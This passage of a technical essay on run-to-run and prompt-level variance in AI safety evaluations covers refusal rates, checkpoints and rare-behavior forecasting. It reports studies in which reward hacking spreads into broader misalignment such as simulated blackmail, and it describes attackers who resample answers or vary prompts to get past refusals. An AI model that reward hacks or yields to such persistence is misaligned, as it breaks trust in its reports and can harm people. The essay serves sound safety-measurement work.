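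The researchers conclude that the language and length of the reasoning are stable while accuracy is noisy, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The Greek share was already at its maximum, so it could hardly vary. Length varied slightly more than the test score, with a standard deviation of about 7% of its mean compared with 6%. Length is still a useful measure because fine-tuning changed it so much from the original model's roughly 1,010 words that a difference of 20 words between seeds hardly matters. No effect on accuracy was large enough to stand out this clearly from the differences between seeds.

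### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Several recent studies found little sign in ordinary test scores that reinforcement learning amplifies small differences between runs, which it might do because the model learns from its own randomly sampled answers. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times from one fine-tuned starting point, and the success rate had a standard deviation of 1 point. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the average scores of three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter model differed by at most about 2 points, and much of the variation on individual tests came from the small number of tasks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the share of programming problems solved had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion parameters and no more than about half a point at 32 billion.

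*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports a much larger standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. The number of runs needed to compare methods grows with the square of the standard deviation. To reliably detect a 2-point improvement, a developer would need about 99 runs of each method if the standard deviation were 5 points, but only about four if it were 1 point. Developers can't assume either figure for a new task without repeated runs.

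Studies of misaligned behavior show larger differences. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on flawed programming problems that it could pass by cheating, known as reward hacking. Models that learn to reward hack can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations, such as blackmailing someone in a simulated office. The researchers tested whether they could prevent this wider misbehavior by first training the model on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable.

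The documents made misalignment worse. Among runs that learned to cheat, each run's average misalignment score was between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them. The cheating rate reached nearly 100% in both groups, so the differences between runs in the same group did not come from how often the models cheated.

The analysis correctly treats each run as one observation, even though each produced hundreds of test conversations. There are 126 ways to divide the nine runs into a first group of five and a second group of four. Only one of them puts the four highest scores in the second group, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008.

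All these larger experiments repeated only the last stages of training. Ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model exist, but they did not include safety training. In the 1-billion-parameter models, most of the variation in refusals came from pretraining, so the small standard deviations from repeating reinforcement learning alone may greatly understate how much a full rerun would change a large model's behavior.

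### Which measures vary

How well a model predicts text varies least between runs. Average accuracy is often steady too, depending on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight pretraining runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which prediction error and accuracy on one sentence-completion test were relatively stable, while accuracy on other tests varied greatly. Much of the variation remained when the runs differed only in their starting weights.

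The successes and failures behind an average vary more between training runs than the average itself does. The kappa of 0.5 in *PolyPythias*, the jailbreak results and the 32-billion-parameter programming models all show this. In one setting for the programming models, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for the share of problems solved but 1.3 points for the share of failures caused by exceeding time or memory limits.

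Behavior can vary even more when the training data leave it undetermined (underspecification), as with the gender correlations in BERT. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times for accuracy and measured how much each version's behavior depended on its reasoning. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even the direction of the effect changed. Political preferences were somewhat steadier in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which repeated five kinds of post-training on three models. The typical standard deviation of a score for agreement with one party's views ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Training on pairs of better and worse answers generally reduced this variation.

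Some behaviors appear in some training runs but not in others. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, some runs never learned to cheat, and the misalignment scores of those runs did not rise. *SimHack* (2026) predicts a probability distribution for when cheating will begin, because cheating can start at different times in repeated runs of one recipe, or not start within the planned training. A B-basis value for such a recipe could be far too high, as it could for the split scores that Zhao and colleagues found.

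The direction of a large effect is usually more reliable than its size. Fine-tuning made models more harmful with every combination of model and data that Fraser and colleagues tried. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), 3-billion-parameter models were trained on artificial data before ordinary text. For each category of task, this had an effect in the same direction in all three runs. A smaller improvement in recalling text word for word appeared in only two of the three.

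For many safety measures, nobody has estimated the variation between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning data for broad misalignment, with one seed for each. Its uncertainty estimates cover the test data but not the training runs, because repeating all 104 would have taken much more computing power. A developer who used those results to set a bound for newly fine-tuned models would have to guess this variance.

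## Checkpoints saved during one training run

A long training run can leave a developer with dozens of checkpoints, and testing them takes far less compute than training another model. Their weights and scores differ slightly, but 30 checkpoints are not equivalent to 30 separate runs because they all share the chance factors of a single run.

### Why checkpoints are alike

Suppose a developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 69,000-step run. The checkpoints at steps 68,000 and 69,000 would share their starting weights and first 68,000 updates. They would differ only by the last 1,000 updates, about 1.4% of the total. Many training recipes also make the updates smaller towards the end, which keeps late checkpoints even closer together.

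We can write the average score of run $i$ at step $t$ as

$$x_{it} = \mu_t + b_i + d_{it},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average over all possible runs at that step, $b_i$ is a lasting run effect, and $d_{it}$ is a temporary deviation. Late checkpoints from one run have the same $b_i$, so it cancels when the developer compares them with each other. Their spread measures the temporary deviations, or late-training noise, plus any trend in $\mu_t$. Adding checkpoints gives a better estimate of that noise but no information about how much $b_i$ varies between runs.

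Checkpoints from one training run show only how much that run varies, just as specimens cut from one composite panel show only how uneven that panel is. Neighboring checkpoints are also more alike than distant ones, as specimens cut side by side may be. If neighboring checkpoints' deviations from the run's average have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further checkpoint, 30 checkpoints estimate even that average only about as well as 10 independent measurements would.

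A bound calculated from checkpoints can therefore be far too high for the recipe. In the refusal example, the between-run variance is 1.5. Suppose that late-training noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and that a developer precisely measures 20 checkpoints whose deviations are independent, which is the most favorable case. The B-basis multiplier for 20 measurements is 1.926, so the limit is about 1 point below the run's mean. As a limit for the last checkpoint of a new run, it would be too high nearly three quarters of the time, instead of the permitted 5%.

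### Late-training noise and seed noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, wanted to know which benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, are reliable enough for developers to choose training data by experimenting on small models. They measured noise as the standard deviation of the scores of a run's last checkpoints divided by their mean, which takes little compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 points during the final 30 checkpoints. Stopping a little earlier or later could change the result by a point or more.

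To compare the noise between checkpoints with the noise between runs, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of the data. For each run they averaged the scores of the last 20 checkpoints, which removes most of the late-training noise, and calculated how much these averages varied between runs. Benchmarks whose scores were noisier across checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. The squared correlation ($R^2$) was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

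The two kinds of noise can be correlated across benchmarks without being equally large. If the standard deviation between runs were three times the late-training noise on every benchmark, $R^2$ would be exactly 1. Part of the correlation probably comes from the benchmarks, since one with few questions or a low average score will look noisy by either measure. That does not matter for choosing a benchmark, which was the purpose of the study, but calculating a tolerance limit requires the actual size of the variation between runs.

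A developer could try to estimate that size by measuring the ratio of the two kinds of noise on a small model, where repeated runs are affordable, and applying it to a large one. I would not trust this for safety behavior without a separate check. The 30 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and programming, and some behaviors may become fixed long before the last checkpoints. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, a run that had settled on the word-order rule early would score 0% at every late checkpoint, so its checkpoints would show no variation even though other runs scored 100%.

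Scores can also vary between checkpoints because the model is still learning. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, saved 21 checkpoints from each of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, scores rose almost without interruption, so most of the spread over a whole run was progress. Because the 210 checkpoints came from only ten runs, the researchers calculated seed variation by taking the standard deviation across the runs at each stage, then averaging it over the 21 stages. The result for ARC Challenge was 0.80 points.

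Checkpoints are more useful for removing late-training noise than for replacing runs. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million parameters to predict which of two data recipes would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, they predicted correctly for 68.9% of pairs when they scored only the final checkpoints, and for 71.3% when they averaged the scores of several late checkpoints at both sizes. The small gain is consistent with the fact that averaging checkpoints from the same run does not remove the run effect.

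### Equal scores before post-training, different scores after

Two checkpoints that behave alike can still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model checkpoint saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount, from a different source: web text, web text filtered another way, writing about values and how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

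The researchers then gave every branch the same post-training. They first trained each model on example conversations, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and then did preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, using data about general helpfulness. They measured the share of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over three test sets, and repeated the post-training with three seeds. They also post-trained the original checkpoint without extra pretraining.

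| Extra pretraining | Refusal rate after example conversations | Points lost during preference training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 37.8 |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 |

Before preference training, the safety branch refused slightly less often than the web branch. It then lost 8.2 points less, an advantage that a test after the first stage would not have revealed. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, and the other three sources gave little or none.

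The order of the data also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained on both filtered web text and safety text, the average loss was about 21 points with the safety text last and 36 with it first. The type of post-training mattered less. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to teach the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1.

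The comparison with the original checkpoint comes closest to comparing neighboring checkpoints. After only 1% more pretraining on web text, the model lost 5.6 points less in preference training than the original checkpoint did. But the web text was not the next part of the original training data, so this difference is not an estimate of ordinary checkpoint noise. The six data sources are fixed effects that the researchers chose, so the spread between the branches can't naturally be interpreted as a random variance.

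The three seeds repeat only the post-training, so the small standard deviations (0.8 points for the web branch's loss and 0.1 for the safety branch's) do not include random variation from the extra pretraining. The main result is less likely to be due to chance because, in a second model from the Pythia family, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5.

The effect may be much smaller in a model that has trained for longer. With the same 500 million tokens added after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the safety branch's advantage was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across the three seeds, so the true advantage could easily be zero. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. The safety branch of the main model also refused harmless requests more often, and the two branches' answers differed at most weakly when a separate program rated them for harm.

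These results show that a bound on refusals at one stage of training may not hold after the next stage, even if that stage has nothing to do with safety. They do not show that late data will strongly affect a large commercial model.

### Which snapshots developers test

Developers face this problem when they test a model before it is finished. They often call checkpoints "snapshots", and they publish many of their test results in a system card, a document released with the model.

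Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards, so evidence about the weights of one applies to the other. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgment on the "production release candidate" and "the trends we observed leading up to it". This differs from reporting the worst result from any snapshot or considering only the final one.

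Anthropic did not run all of its biological and chemical tests on the final snapshot. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so the company took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Participants in the human-run exercises also generally used an "earlier (but representative)" helpful-only snapshot. The company ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final version. The card is not entirely consistent about which snapshots were used, since its summary of the risk findings includes the sentence "All the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot".

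Using a helpful-only version makes sense for a claim about dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses would score too low, but a claim about how often the released model refuses can't be tested this way. The results apply to the released weights only if the tested version is representative, meaning that later training did not add much ability. Testers could check this by giving both versions tasks that neither refuses.

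OpenAI had earlier made a similar judgment about its o1 models. The *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card lists results from a near-final checkpoint and from the version released on December 5, 2024. OpenAI continued post-training between the two, but described the changes as incremental improvements, mainly in following formats and instructions. It judged that its earlier frontier tests still applied, and warned that exact results for the model in use "may vary slightly".

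That judgment is more plausible for abilities than for refusals. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, preference training lowered refusal by 24 to 32 points but barely changed average scores on four ability tests. The models were small and scored close to chance on one of those tests, so this is limited evidence about o1. Still, a developer with little time before a release would do better to repeat the refusal tests than the ability tests.

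### How choosing a checkpoint biases its score

A developer who compares checkpoints and releases the best one has not drawn it at random from the run. Its test score is also likely to be too high, because it may have scored best partly by luck.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten checkpoints have true refusal rates with a mean of 94% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The developer tests each on its own random set of 500 harmful requests, which adds a measurement error of about 1.06 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of

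$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.06^2} \approx 1.17.$$

The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 95.8%. But only about 18% of the variance in the scores ($0.5^2/1.17^2$) reflects real differences between checkpoints, and the rest is measurement error. The checkpoint with the best score therefore has a true rate of only 94.3% on average, 1.5 points below its score. With 5,000 requests per checkpoint, this gap would fall to about 0.3 points.

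Testing every checkpoint on the same requests reduces the bias, because an easy set then helps all of them equally. Some bias remains, since one checkpoint may happen to do well on those requests. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on requests that weren't used to choose it. The ordinary formulas then give a valid bound for the released weights. Testing only the final checkpoint is not enough if the developer used the same test to decide when to stop training.

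Choosing for one quality can also make another worse. After preference training in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the web branch averaged 41.1% on the four ability tests and the safety branch averaged 40.2%. A developer choosing by ability alone would have released the web branch, which lost more of its refusals.

For a claim about the recipe, the recipe includes the rule for selecting a checkpoint. If the developer always releases the best of ten checkpoints, each repeated run has to apply the same rule and then run a fresh test on the selected checkpoint. Ten such runs produce 100 checkpoints, but only the ten selected ones are draws from the population of models that the developer would release.

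### Claims that checkpoints can support

Checkpoints from one run are good evidence of how much a score depends on when training stopped. If the scores of the last 20 checkpoints vary by 3 points, a 1-point difference between two final models could easily be late-training noise. A small spread does not show that the difference is meaningful, though, because scores may vary more between runs than between checkpoints of the same run.

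Checkpoints can also show a trend. If a dangerous ability rises steadily over several checkpoints and then drops sharply in the final one, the testers have a reason to look for a cause, such as new refusals or a fault in the test. With only the final score, they might accept the low result.

A single bad checkpoint proves that the recipe can produce the behavior at some point in training. But 29 good checkpoints from one run do not support the claim that 90% of runs would be good, because the counting argument requires independent draws. If the developer took the last 29 checkpoints instead of choosing 29 at random, they also do not support the claim that 90% of that run's checkpoints are good.

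When a developer has several runs, checkpoints can improve the estimate of each run's average, just as extra specimens do for a batch. With five runs of 20 checkpoints each, the developer has five averages and must use the B-basis multiplier for five measurements, not the much smaller one for 100.

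## Prompts and repeated answers from one model

Even when a model's weights are fixed, its scores depend on which answers the software samples and which prompts the tester chooses. A tester can easily study the effect of sampling by repeating a prompt as often as the budget allows. The effect of prompt choice is harder to study, because a claim about real use covers requests that nobody has written yet.

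### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 60% chance of starting its answer with a refusal and a 40% chance of starting to help. At 0.5, the chance of a refusal rises to 69%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model refuses every time.

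The claim therefore holds only for the temperature used in testing. A tester who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores measures behavior that users at the ordinary setting will not see. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly varies across true-or-false questions and is spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average score is 66.7% at a temperature of 1 but 75% at zero, where the model always gives its more likely answer. In a safety test, the same effect could hide a harmful answer that a prompt produces 40% of the time at the ordinary setting.

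Even at temperature zero, a model does not always give identical answers, because rounding differences like those in training can arise when the processors handle a different number of requests together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) compared five answers to each of 876 harmful prompts at this setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

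### Refusals that change between answers

Different wording matters less if the model refuses either way. Larsen tested how often the decision itself changes by having four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A prompt flips if its answers do not all get the same label.

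| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Across all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The paper's main result, that 18% to 28% of prompts flip, comes from the last column, but that column mixes four temperatures and uses 20 answers per prompt instead of five, which gives each prompt more chances to flip. If every answer had a 5% chance of getting a different label, about 23% of prompts would flip in five answers and 64% in 20. Flip rates are comparable only between tests that use the same number of answers per prompt.

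The labels also account for some of the flips. Counting partial help as a refusal lowers the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowers it to 17.8%. In at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, the judge gave different labels to five identical answers.

For Llama, Larsen also checked how often a single answer had the same label as the majority of the five answers. It did for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These rates are slightly inflated because the single answer is one of the five. Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety test.

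Sampling several answers per prompt is right if the developer needs to know which prompts are dangerous. For the overall refusal rate, one answer per prompt is often enough, because sampling errors on different prompts largely cancel. If one answer in ten differs from the majority, sampling adds a standard error of at most about 1 point to a refusal rate measured over 876 prompts.

A tester with few answers per prompt can also use the answers to other prompts, by assuming that the success rates of all the prompts follow a common distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does this for repeated tests of one fixed system. Its estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

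### More answers to the same prompts

Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part, as in the formula for runs and prompts.

In Miller's worked example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering every question twice removes a third of the variance in the model's average score, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. The table shows the effect for a test with 1,000 questions.

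| Answers per question | Standard error for these 1,000 questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 | 0.91 points | 1.29 points |
| 4 | 0.65 points | 1.12 points |
| 100 | 0.13 points | 0.92 points |

With 100 answers per question, the tester knows almost exactly how the model does on these 1,000 questions, but knows little more about other questions than with four answers each. If new questions are available, asking them is more useful than repeating the old ones. Asking 4,000 questions once each takes as many answers as asking 1,000 questions four times, and lowers the standard error for all similar questions to 0.79 points.

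Treating the 100,000 answers in the last row as independent would give a standard error of 0.16 points, nearly six times too small for a claim about similar questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls this kind of error pseudoreplication. Pooling specimens from a few batches is the same mistake.

Questions can also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

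Researchers sometimes resample answers because they lack the computing power to retrain. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to give more helpful but still safe answers to sensitive prompts. They didn't have enough computing power to retrain every model with several seeds, so they kept the fine-tuned weights fixed and had two of the models each answer 50 prompts five times. A judge rated the fine-tuned model's answer more helpful than the original model's 89.4% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 70.7% of the time for Phi-4, with standard deviations across the five rounds of 3.9 and 3.1 points.

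These spreads are small compared with the improvement, so lucky sampling is an unlikely explanation for it. But they do not include the luck of fine-tuning, and the researchers write that the check "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining". It also says little about other prompts. A rough calculation for Phi-4 gives the five-round average a standard error of 1.4 points for those 50 prompts, but about 6 points for similar prompts in general. (The paper's main results use many more prompts.)

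### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The two standard errors in the table above are for different quantities. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those in the test. The questions are a fixed effect for benchmark accuracy and a random effect for generalized accuracy.

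The same average score is often the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which one a tester means. The uncertainty differs because the estimate of generalized accuracy is also uncertain due to which questions ended up in the test. According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of the publication, the usual calculation (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of their number) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

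Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In an invented example, models A and B each answer 200 questions 20 times. A averages 74% and B 71%. A is much better on some questions and B on others, so the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and for each model the variance of repeated answers to one question averages 0.08.

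| Claim | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on these 200 questions | $\sqrt{2 \times 0.08/4000}$ = 0.6 points | 1.8 to 4.2 points |
| A is better on questions like these | $\sqrt{0.3^2/200 + 2 \times 0.08/4000}$ = 2.2 points | −1.3 to 7.3 points |

The first interval excludes zero, so A is better on this test. The second includes zero, so another 200 questions of the same kind could easily favor B. Unlimited answers to the same 200 questions would hardly narrow the second interval. The tester would need about 420 questions for the interval around a 3-point difference to exclude zero.

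Published rankings contain many gaps of this size. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. "Mixed" means that the statistical model has both fixed and random effects. In a simple version, the chance $p_{mq}$ that language model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly follows

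$$\log\frac{p_{mq}}{1-p_{mq}} = a_m - d_q,$$

where $a_m$ is the language model's ability and $d_q$ is the question's difficulty. The abilities are fixed effects, and the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. This approach gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The gain depends on extra assumptions, though NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them. The simple version above would not suit models A and B, for example, because it assumes that a question that is harder for one model is harder for the other.

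Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were valid. The models answered individual questions more consistently on the table task than on the argument task, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

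This difference can matter more for safety than the average does. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton researchers to another NIST document, points out that developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks. If the model fails on different tasks each time, developers have no fixed list of tasks to work from.

### Words as a sample of a language

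Psychologists faced this problem with words decades before AI researchers faced it with prompts. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and times 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Even if people read nouns and verbs equally fast on average, these 20 nouns may happen to be easy. If average reading times vary between words with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, two random lists of 20 words will typically differ by about 13 milliseconds. Testing more people only measures that chance difference more precisely, which makes it easier to mistake for a general difference between nouns and verbs.

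The psychologist Herbert Clark made the problem widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which the experimenter treats the people as a random sample but the words as if they were the whole language. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog article, credits Coleman with raising it first, in 1964. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people or only among words gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

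The blog article adds that the same problem can arise with faces, voices or logic puzzles, and that treating the items as fixed is not always an error. If a company forbids its chatbot to reveal any of 40 trade secrets, a test with one question about each secret covers all 40. The tester can treat the secrets as fixed, although users could phrase the questions in other ways.

In an AI test, repeated answers are like the extra readers and prompts are like the words. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population". This is close to Fisher's hypothetical infinite population, and it lets a tester put error bars on a score even if the test is the only one of its kind. But the error bars are right only if the questions resemble random draws from a population that someone cares about.

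### Whether test prompts are a random sample

People write benchmark questions, then filter them for quality, difficulty and variety. Larsen's 876 prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and Larsen removed duplicates and near-duplicates. This filtering is sensible for a test, but it changes how often each kind of request appears. A request that a thousand users make in almost the same words counts once, the same as a request that nobody has made outside a laboratory.

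The mix of prompts can matter more than the error bar, and sampling more prompts from the same collection would not reveal its effect. In the English part of LinguaSafe, one of the two prompt collections used for SHARD, about 44% of prompts are explicitly harmful and 9% are harmless. Before any fine-tuning, SHARD's rewritten answers beat the originals 63.4% of the time on the explicitly harmful prompts and lost 21.4% of the time. On harmless prompts, they won and lost equally often, about 32% of the time each. With the collection's own mix, wins exceed losses by about 27 percentage points. If 70% of prompts were harmless and each of the three more harmful levels made up 10%, the margin would be about 6 points.

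*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) cites several studies in which minor rephrasings significantly changed a model's outputs. It also notes that efforts to add confidence intervals have mostly addressed the limited number of questions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, similarly argues that larger tests and tighter intervals reduce the error only for the benchmark's own distribution of questions.

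A developer can come closer to real use by sampling prompts from users' conversations. A random sample of last month's prompts supports an ordinary bound for last month. It supports one for next month only if use stays similar, which is Deming's problem of predicting future conditions. Use may change when the developer adds a feature, a new group of customers arrives or people learn what the model can do.

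### Percentile claims and worst-case claims

Attackers are a more serious problem for a percentile claim because they look for prompts that work. Even if a model answers 299 random prompts safely, the counting argument covers only 99% of such prompts. An attacker needs only one prompt from the remaining 1% and can try variations until one succeeds. A prompt that once made up one request in a billion can be sent thousands of times a day after someone publishes it, even though the model hasn't changed.

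The frequency of harmful prompts depends partly on the model's own weaknesses. If a developer fixes one weakness, attackers move to another, so even a complete record of past attacks is not a random sample of future ones. Separately trained models also fail in different ways, so a collection of prompts that caused one model to fail may miss the worst prompts for another.

Random sampling of answers helps attackers as well. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. In Larsen's data, a model complied at least once with 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, and for those the median expected number of attempts needed to succeed was two. That median leaves out the 87% of combinations where the model never complied, so it does not show that most refusals give way after two attempts. A median of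 two means that on about half of the 454, the model complied at least half the time.

A worst-case claim is that no prompt in a defined set, such as all prompts of up to 20 tokens, will produce the behavior, so it involves no frequencies. One counterexample is enough to disprove it. Random testing cannot prove it, because any untested prompt could be a successful attack, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, far too many to test.

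Percentile claims suit minor harms, such as wasting a user's time, where the share of bad answers matters most. Worst-case claims are more suitable when a single answer could help someone make a weapon, since even a small share of such answers could be dangerous. The Princeton researchers recommend that testers report worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures along with averages.

A developer can also make a percentile claim about attackers instead of prompts. Suppose the developer randomly selects 29 people from a pool of professional security testers and gives each ten hours to break the model, working alone. If all 29 fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the pool would fail under the same conditions. This bound accounts for testers adapting to the model's answers, but it does not cover attackers who have more time or better tools, or who share what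 they learn.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

Even without attackers, a model in wide use receives far more prompts than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from a small sample of prompts by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior. A model may refuse a prompt in every test and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying, so this probability is more informative than the refusals.

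The forecast uses only the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and use a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. For many distributions, if $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, then $\log S(\psi)$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, at the high end. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

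As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
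| 100 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% |

A tester who samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not see the bad behavior. But among 100,000 prompts, the worst one would produce it about once in 60 attempts.

The overall risk can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce the behavior. If each of 500,000 prompts had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing it, the probability of at least one occurrence would be 99.3%.

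Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The counting argument would require about 270,000 prompts without a failure to bound the failure rate at one prompt in 90,000.

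The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, in many of these errors both probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute difference was below 0.02.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A B-basis value, however, is allowed to err on the unsafe side in only 5% of samples. The forecast is a best estimate with no stated confidence, so a developer who wants a bound would have to add a margin. The researchers list uncertainty estimates as future work.

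Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling answers, but a real attacker would accept many wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word, such as the name of an ingredient. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The smaller experiment is better evidence for real use, but measuring small probabilities by sampling takes many answers.

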